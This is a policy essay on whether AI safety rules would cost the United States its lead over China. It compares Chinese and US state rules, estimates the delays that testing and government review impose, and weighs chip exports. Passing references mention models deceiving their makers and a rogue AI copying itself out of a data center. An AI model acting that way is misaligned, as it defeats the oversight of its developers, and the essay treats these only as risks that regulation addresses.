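Chinese companies have strong commercial reasons to keep publishing their model weights. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* lists goodwill, attention from investors and engineers, and business for Chinese cloud services. Publishing also lets others run a company's current model, which helps if the company has too few chips to serve many users while it trains the next one. A speaker on the Sinica Podcast said the state was weighing how competitive the models are against concerns about cybersecurity and whether AI can be controlled.

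The balance may be shifting toward control. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* expects that China may introduce a system that regulates models according to their risk. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reports that from June 2026 officials were also discussing limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. By late October China had new AI export controls, but AI Safety in China judged that they were "not the end of open weight."

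Those controls could reduce the spread of dangerous models, but they also weaken one argument that China isn't racing. Rendall and colleagues had cited as evidence the absence of the secrecy and technology controls seen in the nuclear arms race. A country that restricts exports of its best AI looks somewhat more like a competitor in such a race, even if its motive is cybersecurity.

### How the rules compare

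| | China's main binding rules | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of public generative AI services in mainland China, whatever the model's size | Developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for large companies |
| Before release | Security assessment and filing for most public services | A published report on each new model; no approval |
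| Main concern | Banned content, discrimination, privacy, mislabeled content | Mass casualties, very large damage, loss of control |
| Published plan for catastrophic risk | Not required | Required of large developers |
| Models used only inside the company | Exempt from the 2023 measures | Large developers must address the risks |
| Incident reports | Illegal content; serious cybersecurity incidents, generally within 4 hours | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states |
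| Independent audit | Optional | Required in Illinois from 2028 |
| Open-weight release | Covered when someone uses the model for a public service in China | Covered like any other release |
| Penalties | Fines of up to 10 million yuan in the gravest cases; suspension of the service | Up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $3 million for repeat violations in the other two states |

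Chinese developers face more official control than American ones before they launch a chatbot, but they have fewer binding duties related to catastrophic risks. A model could answer every question about socialist values acceptably and still help someone break into a power plant.

### Will China "play by our rules"?

David Sacks's warning that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules" is largely right if the rules are those in SB 53. No binding Chinese rule requires developers to publish a plan for catastrophic risk, assess the dangers of models they use internally, or report that a model deceived its makers. A promise from Beijing would not be enough either. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations sees little willingness in China to make and keep strong international commitments on AI safety, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at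 Xi-Trump talks*.

But Sacks also objected to proposals for federal approval of new models, and China's experience weakens that objection. China has required something close to approval for public chatbots since 2023, and its developers came within months of the American frontier during that time, so official approval evidently doesn't make fast progress impossible.

China's experience rules out the strong claim that a country has to leave its AI companies alone in order to compete. But Chinese developers might have moved faster without the approval requirement, and they can publish a model's parameters abroad without waiting for the CAC. A test for biological or hacking abilities could also take longer than a test of political answers.

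The Chinese state has more power over its companies than the American government does, and uses it more often. But most of that effort goes into controlling what citizens read, which does little for Americans worried about extinction. People who answer Sacks by saying that China regulates AI more strictly than America are therefore also only partly right.

China could tighten its rules on catastrophic risk fairly quickly. The CAC already decides which chatbots may launch, so it could add tests for dangerous capabilities to its existing assessment. A Foreign Ministry official said in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, and legal experts have drafted possible laws. It is uncertain whether the government will tighten the rules, since TC260 puts development first and local governments are paying to attract developers.

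American policy may affect how China regulates AI. Samm Sacks, a specialist at New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant there complained that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is one person's account, but it suggests that Chinese opponents of regulation can also use the race argument, by pointing to what the Americans are doing.

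## How much would safety rules slow American developers?

The disclosure laws now in force probably shorten American developers' lead by a few days at most. A 30-day government review of each new model could delay its public release by a month, but the developer could work on the next one in the meantime. An approval process that took as long as drug approval would be a serious problem for a country only six to nine months ahead. The race argument's third premise, that a rule would slow developers enough to matter, is therefore weak when applied to laws like California's SB 53 and much stronger when applied to a slow licensing system.

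### Alexander's estimate

In November 2025, Scott Alexander tried to put a number on the cost in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He reasoned as follows:

1. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already test models for dangerous abilities. He estimates their budgets at $5 million and $15 million a year, and assumes that OpenAI would have to spend $25 million to do similar work.
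2. He expects GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add about a thousandth to the cost.
3. People who work at AI labs told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests themselves. They suggested 1 percent of training costs in total.
4. The next rules on safety advocates' list, as far as he had heard, were outside audits and technology to track the location of chips. He guesses that these would add another 1 percent.

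Alexander says the United States has ten times as much compute as China. If training becomes 2 percent more expensive, American companies can train a model about 9.8 times as big as China's best, instead of ten times as big.

He stops there, but his figures also give an answer in days. He equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. If each further doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, the delay is

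lead × log(1.02) / log(10)

That is 0.9 percent of one to two years, or about three to six days. As another check, if training compute grows fourfold a year, a developer makes up 2 percent in about five days.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer some support for converting compute into time. In their model, the length of the tasks AI can complete grows in proportion to the growth in compute. But the model excludes the possibility of AI rapidly improving itself through better software alone. If that happened, a delay of a few days might matter much more.

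### What has dated

The training cost now looks far too high. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the company's largest models could still have used more. The forecast *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* includes a guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations for the biggest models of 2026.

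At $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip running at 40 percent of its top speed, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million and 1.3 × 10²⁷ cost about $1.8 billion. Alexander's $25 million for testing would be 18 percent of the first sum and 1.4 percent of the second.

Those percentages exaggerate the burden, because $25 million would pay for a year of tests on several models, and developers also spend heavily on experiments, failed runs and researchers. But the percentages still show that Alexander's figure of one thousandth is unreliable. The figure of 1 percent is more credible because it came from people who knew their companies' costs, although they gave it informally and he doesn't name them.

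OpenAI has since published a firmer number in *GPT-5.6*, its safety report on the model of that name. The company reports spending over 700,000 Nvidia A100 chip-hours on an automated search for ways around the model's safeguards. Even at full speed, those chips would have performed about 8 × 10²³ operations, which is less than 1 percent of a 10²⁶ training run and about 0.06 percent of the largest run. This figure excludes the work of human experts who also tested the model, and their time may have cost more.

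Alexander's other inputs are out of date, and updating them lowers his estimate. By recent estimates, the United States has seven to nine times as much compute as China, and its models are six to nine months ahead. If a sevenfold compute advantage corresponds to that lead, a 2 percent cost would set American developers back by two or three days.

Alexander also considers that he may be wrong by a factor of ten. By his original conversion, a 10 percent cost would mean a delay of 15 to 30 days. Ten such burdens would double the cost of training and set developers back by about four to seven months, which could erase most or all of the lead. He accepts that costs on this scale might decide a close race.

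Money may also be the wrong measure of the slowdown. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed more than extra compute to recent progress. If so, a rule that kept a few of the best researchers busy with paperwork could slow a developer more than the rule's share of the budget suggests.

Safety advocates now ask for more than Alexander expected. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded outside evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. The first three resemble the rules whose cost Alexander estimated, though giving evaluators the same access as employees goes further. The last two are meant to slow development.

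*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example of pacing in which a company cuts the share of its compute devoted to improving AI capabilities from 66 percent to 20 percent. By Alexander's conversion, this cut would set American developers back about six to twelve months if China did not make a similar one. His reassuring estimate does not apply to rules of this kind.

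### Delaying a release and delaying development

David Sacks told Fox Business in June 2026 that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts." If the government reviewed each new model for 30 days, and no other work continued during the review, the delay would equal 11 to 17 percent of that lead.

While officials tested the finished model, the developer could use it for its own research and start training the next one. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* notes that companies increasingly use their AI systems to build the next version. A model can do that work before its public release.

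Unless reviewers fall behind, a fixed 30-day wait also doesn't accumulate from one model to the next. A company that releases a model every two months would release each one a month later, but it would still release six a year.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to have safety protocols, security protections and a full shutdown capability in place before they began training. A company that was not ready would have had to postpone development. SB 53 focuses on deployment instead.

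In 2026, the US government delayed the public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that officials wanted only approved partners to have the model at first. The government had never made such a request before a launch. OpenAI began a limited preview the next day. After CAISI ran more tests and the Commerce Department approved the launch, OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government*.

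That was a 13-day delay in releasing a model that already existed. One outside tester, the head of a software company, said he had been using the model "for months," according to Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026).

Release delays still have drawbacks. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI complained that the process kept its best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer networks, and said that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. The developer also loses sales, which leaves it less money for its next model.

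But a delay can also slow China down. Chinese companies can't train on an American model's answers until they have access to it, so keeping the model private for another month postpones this training, known as distillation, by up to a month.

### The June 2026 order

In the White House's text of the June order, the 30-day review period comes before a developer shares a model with trusted partners, who get it before the public does. If the partners then had the model to themselves for 13 days, as with GPT-5.6, the public could receive it 43 days after the government did.

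A company that planned ahead might lose none of those 43 days. The order counts back from the date when a developer plans to share the model, so officials can test it while the company finishes its own checks. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), the law firm Skadden tells clients that developers should consider whether to allow for the 30 days in their release schedules.

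The table compares these cases with a lead of six to nine months. It assumes that the whole period is a delay.

| Case | Length | What it holds up | Share of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that add 2 percent to training costs | 3 to 6 days | Development | 1 to 3% |
| Rules that add 10 percent | 15 to 30 days | Development | 6 to 17% |
| Limited preview of GPT-5.6 | 13 days | Public release | 5 to 7% |
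| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 19 days | Access to released models | 7 to 10% |
| Review in the June order | Up to 30 days | Release to partners | Up to 11 to 17% |
| Review in the May draft, according to BGR Group | Up to 90 days | Release to partners | Up to 33 to 50% |

The suspension was the least orderly of these delays. On June 12 the government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore shut off both models for everyone until July 1.

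Neither delay came from a safety law. Opponents of regulation can fairly cite both as examples of what officials do once they have power over releases. Supporters can reply that officials improvised because they had no settled procedure, and that companies could have planned around a published standard with a deadline.

### Evidence since SB 53 took effect

SB 53 has not visibly slowed American releases. After it came into force in January 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and released Fable 5 in June, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July. That month, Axios described the leading companies as moving "at breakneck speed."

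There is much less evidence about compliance costs. Law firms' guides describe the tasks involved but don't estimate what they cost. The National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), for example, advises companies to work out whether the law covers them and to start setting up the internal governance it requires. That takes lawyers and managers, but a developer can do it without interrupting a training run.

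Government testing also seems compatible with fast releases. Before the June order, CAISI had completed more than 40 model assessments, some on unreleased models, and every major American lab had agreed to take part, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*.

This evidence counts against the claim that disclosure rules cripple developers, but it can't rule out a delay of a few days, because nobody can observe how fast the same companies would have moved without the law. SB 53 also largely required what the major developers were already doing, so one would expect it to have little effect. The evidence is of little use for judging stricter laws, and the New York and Illinois acts have not yet taken effect.

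### Abiri's case that regulation can help

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, goes further than Alexander in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He calls the race argument the "Regulation Sacrifice," the belief that every extra month of speed does more for national security than removing any risk through oversight would. He argues that this belief depends on three assumptions: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that rules impose large costs or delays, and that reaching the frontier first brings more security than danger.

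He answers the first by pointing to how quickly AI spreads. On one leaderboard, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Efficiency gains, published research and researchers who change jobs help followers catch up. He argues that if a lead lasts only months, it isn't worth giving up safety rules for.

This is a good argument against expecting deregulation to bring permanent dominance. But if the lead is short, a given delay uses up a larger share of it. Sacks could accept Abiri's evidence and cite it as another reason to avoid even short delays.

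On costs, Abiri says that well-designed rules often speed innovation up. His main examples come from outside frontier AI:

- IBM reported that using common standards for the origin of data cut the time it took to clear data for use by 58 percent for outside data and 62 percent for its own.
- Britain's financial regulator let companies test new products under supervision, in what it called a sandbox. This cut the time to authorization by 40 percent compared with the usual process.
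- The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cut its median review time for new drugs from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the system and let it collect fees from drug companies.
- A review of 58 international studies, he writes, found that environmental regulation consistently drives innovation.

These examples show that good regulation can be faster than bad regulation, but most don't show that it is faster than no regulation. The sandbox and drug figures compare a quick regulator with a slow one. IBM's numbers are the company's own and concern one step in handling data. Companies that got into the sandbox may already have been more promising, which makes their later success in raising money hard to interpret.

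The drug example supports Sacks's warning about "an FDA for AI," because the FDA's improved review time of 9.9 months is longer than the American lead. If a regulator kept frontier models off the market for that long, Chinese companies could sell equivalent models first, even if American developers continued their research.

Environmental rules are a better comparison, because they can lead companies to find cheaper ways to work or, in the case of an automaker that invents a cleaner engine, a better product to sell. Safety rules may not bring AI developers a similar benefit, since discovering that a model can help build a weapon may only give its developer a reason to delay releasing it.

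Abiri's most useful evidence comes from China. He reports that the technology company Baidu had to hold back its ERNIE Bot chatbot for about six months while regulators completed its security assessment. By early September 2023, less than a month after China's rules for generative AI took effect, 11 companies had approval. He writes that once the paperwork was standardized, most leading Chinese models got approval in weeks.

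A new approval system can therefore cause a long delay at first and a short one later. An American system might do the same, but the lead over China is six to nine months, so even one six-month delay would erase most or all of it.

Abiri also replies to people who blame regulation for Europe's weakness in technology. Drawing on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, he says that shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labor markets explain much more of that weakness than regulation does. Bradford accepts that digital rules impose real costs, especially on smaller firms.

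### The opponents' best points

The complaint about conflicting state laws is strongest for companies that use AI. Alexander himself makes this complaint about Colorado's 2024 law, which requires schools, hospitals and businesses that make decisions with AI to assess it for discrimination every year, notify the people affected and let them appeal. He thinks laws like this could discourage adoption and keep start-ups out of the market. China also hopes to win by using AI widely, so this burden might help it more than a small cost to OpenAI would.

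The conflict is milder for frontier developers so far because the three state laws are similar. A company could meet all three reporting deadlines by following the shortest. But states could keep adding rules, or New York's regulator could demand different reports. A single federal law, which Sacks wants, would solve that problem whether the law was weak or strict.

Small firms have reason to worry about fixed costs. Testing that cost $25 million a year would take 5 percent of revenue for a company at SB 53's $500 million threshold, but only 0.25 percent for one with $10 billion in revenue. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* explains that the thresholds exclude many companies for this reason. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that the compute threshold may now exclude too much, since a model can advance the frontier without reaching 10²⁶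 operations.

Open-weight developers are harder to accommodate, because they cannot withdraw a model once they have released it. A law that required developers to be able to withdraw a model after an accident would in effect ban open-weight releases of the models it covered. The strongest open-weight models are already Chinese, so a ban on American ones would leave more of that market to China.

Opponents also have a point that voluntary standards don't always stay voluntary. The June order rules out mandatory licensing, but according to the legal commentary site Mondaq, participation may become nearly mandatory in practice because companies that refuse risk national security scrutiny and damage to their reputations. OpenAI's compliance with a request it openly disliked is consistent with this. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the framework as "voluntary in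 form" and notes how much machinery the order builds around it. Skadden says the framework could become the basis for heavier federal oversight.

Secrecy about which models a rule covers makes it harder for developers to plan. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported in August that the threshold for covered models was classified, and that companies wanted to know early whether models still in development would fall under the framework. A developer that can't find out might postpone a project, so a rule about releases could also delay development.

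### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Large AI companies could do this by supporting requirements that their smaller competitors can't afford.

The federal framework is the best example so far. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that discussed it at the White House in August 2026, and that smaller labs were unhappy. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and that groups on both the left and the right wanted the government to publish the text. Companies that have read the rules can prepare for them, while their rivals have to guess what the rules require.

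The companies have also gained influence over safety standards without a law. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which promises independent audits and stronger internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers this move toward self-regulation positive in many ways, though it leaves questions open.

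If six of the largest companies accept audits voluntarily, a law requiring them to be audited should not slow them much. Their acceptance also adds to suspicions of regulatory capture, because a later law might require everyone else to meet the standards they chose.

Regulatory capture is a weaker explanation for the state laws. SB 53 exempts small companies from its heavier duties, and the amendments to New York's act reduced the burden on the largest developers. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president have also funded a political committee that opposes state regulation, which they would be unlikely to do if strict rules mainly benefited big companies. However, Anthropic has supported the laws, and it might benefit from rules that suit its existing practices.

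Regulatory capture is also a separate problem from losing to China. Rules that entrenched OpenAI and Google could harm consumers and start-ups without slowing the companies at the frontier. Such rules would weaken the American position in the long run if they kept out a new company with a better idea.

### How a rule could protect the lead

Alexander argues that safety rules might help the United States stay ahead, and his best example is preventing theft. A Chinese company that stole a model's parameters, or weights, would have the product of the whole training run without repeating the work. Security that stops a rogue AI from copying itself out of a data center also makes it harder for spies to steal the weights.

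Suppose stealing the best American model would wipe out a lead of six to nine months. A rule that delayed American developers by three to six days would then, on average, preserve as much of the lead as it used up if it lowered the chance of such a theft by roughly 1 to 3 percentage points. The reduction would actually have to be somewhat larger, because a thief would still lack American chips and know-how, and American companies would regain part of their lead with the next model.

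SB 53 may not achieve even that reduction, because it lets each developer choose its own level of security. Amodei's proposal to require protection against theft is more likely to protect America's lead.

Alexander also argues that modest rules now could prevent harsh ones later. He compares the possible reaction to an AI accident with what happened to aviation after the September 11 attacks. He thinks rules that added 1 percent to training costs would probably be worth it if they halved the chance of a near-term catastrophe.

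Whether that helps in the race depends on how likely an accident is. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an accident leads Congress to halt new frontier models for six months. Halving that chance saves nine days on average, more than the three to six days that the rules delay developers. If the chance is only 2 percent, halving it saves about two days, and the rules slow developers overall.

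Nobody has shown that disclosure rules would halve the risk, and opponents can reply that an agency created to enforce mild rules could more easily impose strict ones. But the suspension of Fable 5 supports Alexander's view of how governments behave when something alarms them. An administration that had favored a hands-off approach imposed export controls three days after the model's release, so abruptly that Anthropic shut the model off for every user to comply.

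## Would selling chips to China cost more of the lead than safety rules?

Selling China large numbers of advanced chips would probably shorten the American lead by months, while disclosure laws like SB 53 probably shorten it by a few days at most. Critics therefore say that opponents of safety rules who support chip sales, such as David Sacks, undercut their own argument. Sacks and Nvidia reply that sales keep the world using American technology and weaken China's incentive to build its own chips. Beijing has protected its chipmakers anyway, and its limits on imports have also kept chip sales from shortening the American lead much so far.

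### From the Biden controls to the H200

The Biden administration imposed the first broad controls in October 2022. They limited China's access to advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, according to *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The administration tightened the controls a year later. Their stated purpose was to keep China from using American technology to modernize its military, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that issues export licenses.

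Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips, including the H20, that stayed within the limits. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Chinese regulators then barred companies from buying the chip.

That autumn Trump considered selling China the B30A, a cut-down chip from Nvidia's newest generation, Blackwell. He decided against it, but in December he approved sales of the H200, the best chip of the previous generation. The H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025).

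The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned this decision into a rule in January. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse a license for such chips. Now it considers each application separately, provided the exporter meets several conditions:

- Shipments of the chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to American customers.
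- The sales may not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from equally advanced chips for American users.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.
- The buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote use.

The government also collected a 25 percent tariff by routing the chips through the United States. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could allow exports of up to a million chips.

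### Where policy stood in December 2026

The US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Nvidia told investors on November 17 that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter and gave no reason for stopping, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

The administration had just tightened the controls in other ways. Chinese companies could already get around the limits on buying chips by renting them in other countries. A data center abroad now needs a license to use advanced American chips if it provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Exporters also need licenses to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil,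 with an exception for many American companies operating there.

Smuggling is harder to stop. Nvidia had long denied that its most advanced chips were reaching China illegally, but on December 3 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for sending chips to China. Megaspeed, which Nvidia put on a "no-sell" list in June 2025, denies wrongdoing.

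In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. He added that no company could stop smuggling on its own.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), Chris McGuire writes that the most important question is how many chips were diverted, and that Huang did not answer it. He adds that Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after Nvidia stopped selling to it. McGuire expects Congress to pass new controls by the end of the year. One bill would bar sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and another would ban exports of some advanced chipmaking machines.

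### The Institute for Progress scenarios

The best-known estimates of how much chip sales would shrink the US lead come from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favors tight controls. The institute's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) compares how much AI compute the United States and China would each add in 2026. It assumes that American companies make chips equivalent to 6.89 million B300s, Nvidia's flagship, and Chinese companies the equivalent of 167,000. It also assumes that the United States gets three quarters of the American chips that don't go to China, and that its partners get the rest.

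With no exports and no smuggling, the United States adds about 5.17 million B300-equivalents, 31 times as many as China. If smugglers take 4 percent of American production to China, China's total rises to about 443,000 and the American advantage falls to between 11 and 12 times. Scott Alexander uses these figures in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* and rounds the reduced advantage to ten times.

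Legal chip sales to China would reduce the American lead in new compute much further. If China bought 26 percent of Nvidia's planned output, its share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls, the United States would add only four times as much compute as China. In the most extreme scenario, with other American chip companies also selling freely, China would add 1.1 times as much as the United States.

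Those sales scenarios are for the B30A, which Trump refused to sell. For the H200, the institute estimates that unlimited exports would leave the United States with 1.2 to 6.7 times as much new compute as China. The range is wide because nobody knows how many chips China would buy, or how much American developers will use a fast, low-precision kind of arithmetic that Blackwell chips can do but H200s can't.

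However, the January rule limited exports. By the institute's figures, an H200 has roughly a quarter of a B300's processing power, so a million H200s would lower the American advantage from between 11 and 12 times to about seven times.

If a tenfold compute advantage is worth one to two years, as Alexander assumes, these scenarios can be compared with safety rules. The baseline for each change in the table is a world with smuggling but no legal sales.

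| Case | US advantage in compute added in 2026 | Change in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling | 31 times | 5 to 11 months longer |
| Smuggling and 100,000 H200s | About 11 times | 9 to 18 days shorter |
| Smuggling and a million H200s | About 7 times | 2 to 5 months shorter |
| B30A sales at Nvidia's old share | 4 times | 5 to 11 months shorter |
| Safety rules that add 2 percent to training costs | Almost unchanged | 3 to 6 days shorter |

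The chip figures probably overstate the immediate effect, because they cover only one year's new chips and both countries already have many others. However, the scenarios don't count the American chips that China rents abroad. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on such chips in Southeast Asia.

Selling China a million H200s would shrink the lead more than disclosure rules would, even if the chip figures are several times too high. Alexander calls open sales "orders of magnitude worse than any safety regulation," which is too strong if "any" includes an approval process as long as the one for drugs, or a requirement that a company divert most of its compute away from improving its models. Either could reduce the lead by as many months as the B30A sales.

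### The case for selling

Huang told the Senate that the country is best served when "the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology." He also said that America should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that in April he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country."

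This matches Sacks's idea of winning. If Chinese developers buy Nvidia chips, they keep writing software for them. Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, loses customers whose money and experience would help it improve. It then has a harder time competing with Nvidia in other countries, and Beijing has less reason to pay for a domestic replacement. A ban helps Huawei by giving it the whole Chinese market.

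The administration also thought that the H200 would give China little it didn't already have. *Trump's Reprieve for Nvidia's H200 Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025), a Bloomberg report, says Trump approved the chip's sale to China after concluding that Huawei already sold systems with comparable performance. His officials had considered everything from exporting no AI chips to flooding China with them in order to overwhelm Huawei.

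Supporters can add that American control depends on China continuing to want American chips. If China becomes self-sufficient, export controls stop working, and Washington loses its best way to slow Chinese AI in an emergency.

### Does Huawei need the customers?

The argument works only if Huawei is short of customers, but in 2026 it could not make enough chips to meet demand. Its output of computing power is about 4 percent of Nvidia's, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* projects that the share will fall to 2 percent in 2027. Limits on chipmaking machines and memory hold down its production, so Huawei can sell nearly everything it makes whether or not Nvidia is in the market. Nvidia's sales would therefore mostly add to China's computing power rather than replace Huawei's chips.

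Huawei's systems are also a weaker substitute than Trump's reasoning suggests. Huawei can match the performance of an Nvidia server by connecting more of its own chips, but it has to make those extra chips. According to the Institute for Progress, Huawei doesn't plan to produce a chip as good as the H200 until the end of 2027.

The case for selling could become stronger later. Chinese memory production is growing quickly, and Huawei might eventually make more chips than its customers want. Losing business to Nvidia would then hurt Huawei. This is a reason to reconsider the controls in a few years, but it doesn't justify selling large numbers of chips while Huawei can't meet demand.

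AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes a compromise in which the United States would sell only chips that match what Chinese companies can already make in commercial quantities, and would limit how many it sells. Nvidia could then compete with Huawei without giving Chinese developers much better hardware. The limit on numbers matters because many mediocre chips together can do a lot of computing.

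### Beijing's own limits

China's actions suggest that it will keep building its own chips even if it can buy American ones. In early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. According to an earlier report, Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 in total for training models and wanted companies to prefer Chinese chips for running them.

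Chinese companies use Nvidia's chips where domestic ones are weakest, and Beijing reserves much of the remaining business for Chinese chipmakers. This policy gives China much of the benefit of American chips while keeping customers for Huawei.

Chinese companies would like to buy more chips. The price of a server with eight H200s tripled in a year to over 6 million yuan, about $900,000. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a debate in China between people who want to buy the best chips to speed up AI and those who put self-reliance first. So far Beijing has compromised between them, but it could approve the chips awaiting its permission if it decided AI progress was more urgent.

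Beijing's caution also weakens the critics' case in one respect. The Institute for Progress assumed that Chinese companies would buy H200s in large numbers, because China did not restrict them at the time. The actual loss from legal sales has probably been closer to the table's figure of 100,000 chips than to its figure of 1 million. But the American officials who approved the sales could not count on Beijing to be cautious.

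### Tighter chip controls and safety rules together

Anthropic wants the United States to tighten chip controls and also regulate frontier models. In its May 2026 paper on AI leadership in 2028, the company proposed stopping smuggling, closing the overseas rental loophole, restricting chipmaking equipment and punishing distillation. It argued that these steps could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and that Chinese companies might be nearly level if Washington did nothing or loosened the controls.

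In this plan, a longer lead makes safety rules easier to adopt. Anthropic argues that when rivals are nearly level, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments become reluctant to regulate. A 30-day review would use up 4 to 8 percent of a lead of 12 to 24 months, compared with 11 to 17 percent of the current lead.

Alexander supports a similar combination and points out that some measures serve both purposes. Technology that tracks where chips are would help catch smugglers and could later help verify an international agreement to slow down.

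Chip controls may not produce the promised lead, though. After four years of controls, Chinese models were still only months behind. Anthropic blames smuggling, foreign data centers and distillation, but Chinese developers have also become very efficient with the chips they have. Anthropic replies that finding better algorithms takes a lot of compute, so efficiency can't fully make up for a shortage. The November rule closes one of the main loopholes Anthropic identified, so it will be a useful test.

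### Do the controls provoke a race?

Some critics of tight chip controls argue that the controls push China into the race Washington fears. A government that cannot rely on foreign chips has a strong reason to make its own, and if the American lead grows too large, Beijing may make catching up its top priority. BIS justified the 2023 controls by pointing to China's military, but Anthropic speaks openly of "locking in" a lead for democracies, which could add to Beijing's fear of falling behind.

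China's drive for self-sufficiency predates the controls. Anthropic notes that Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 industrial plan and a national chip investment fund years earlier. But the controls may well have made the effort more urgent, and Washington's abrupt reversals on the H20 showed Chinese companies how quickly they could lose access.

Making chips is also different from racing to superintelligence. Export controls may give China more reason to race but make it less able to, since a shortage of compute is one reason Chinese companies have concentrated on practical uses of AI. The added motive could outlast the shortage, because China will eventually make better chips.

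Alexander thinks that people who oppose safety rules because the rules would shrink the American lead can't consistently argue for keeping that lead small so that China doesn't panic.

### What the inconsistency shows

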